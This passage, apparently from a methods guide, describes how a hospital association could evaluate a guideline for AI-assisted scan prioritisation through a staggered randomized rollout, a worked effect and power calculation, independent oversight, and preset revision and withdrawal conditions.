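Records of ordinary work are usually more reliable than people's accounts of it. But written rules, like those Gao and colleagues found in programmers' files, are evidence only that someone wrote them, so the hospitals should use the software's log rather than their own policy documents.

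The indicator for patients needs special care, because someone has to decide which scans really were urgent. Two radiologists from outside the association could judge a sample of the scans later, without knowing which hospitals were using the guideline at the time.

The association staggers the guideline's introduction. It divides the hospitals by lot into four groups of ten, which start in April, July and October 2027 and January 2028. Every hospital eventually gets the guideline, but those still waiting show what would have happened without it.

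By September 2027, 20 hospitals have the guideline and 20 are waiting. Suppose the share of urgent scans read within an hour has risen from 70% to 82% in the hospitals with the guideline, and from 70% to 78% in the others. The estimated effect is then:

(82 − 70) − (78 − 70) = 4 percentage points

Without the waiting hospitals, the association would have credited the guideline with all 12 points. Even the 4-point difference could be due to chance. If the change varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points, comparing 20 hospitals with 20 others can reliably detect only differences of at least about 2.8 × 5 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 4.4 points. Examining more scans in each hospital wouldn't help much, because the main uncertainty comes from differences between hospitals. The association should therefore wait for the later groups' results before announcing success.

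The lottery should assign whole hospitals, because radiologists in the same department talk to each other. People in waiting hospitals may still hear about the guideline and start early. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of the same problem in trials of AI tools, where people in the control group can easily get the tool. It recommends comparing people mainly by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they complied. If only six of ten hospitals follow the guideline, the association should still count all ten, since the six are probably the best organised. The association can report the effect on compliant hospitals separately if it has defined compliance beforehand, for example as judging at least 80% of the sampled scans before opening the ranking.

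A company with a single team can't stagger the guideline's introduction. It can still track two indicators for several months before and after the guideline takes effect, one that the guideline should improve and one that it shouldn't affect. If both improve equally, the guideline is probably not the reason.

Someone who didn't help write the guideline and doesn't work for the association or the supplier should run the lottery, choose the samples and have direct access to the logs. The association should publish the analysis plan before April 2027 and commit to publishing the results whatever they are. A second person should independently score some of the records. If the two scorers often disagree on a requirement, the association should rewrite it before drawing conclusions about the hospitals.

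**Revision date.** The association sets a review for January 2029, just after the deadline for 30 hospitals to notify their patients. It should review the guideline earlier if the supplier replaces the underlying model or three incidents occur that the text doesn't cover. Until the last group has started, it should change the text only to prevent harm. Otherwise, later groups would receive a different guideline, and nobody could tell which version had worked. Each version needs a number and a date.

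**Conditions for withdrawal.** People who have spent two years on a guideline are reluctant to give it up, so the association should settle the conditions while it still expects success:

- If between 15 and 29 hospitals notify patients by the end of 2028, the association revises the guideline. If 14 or fewer do, it withdraws the requirement, because it expected that many without a guideline.
- If patients with urgent scans are no better off after one revision and another year of measurement, it drops the rule about judging scans in advance, which takes radiologists' time.
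- If patients with less urgent scans wait more than two days longer than before, and the waiting hospitals show no similar delay, it suspends that rule immediately.
- If a law or binding standard comes to require the same thing, it replaces its own wording with a reference to that text.

A withdrawn guideline should stay online with the date of withdrawal, the reason and the evaluation results. Hospitals may have copied its requirements into supplier contracts and need to know which ones to remove.
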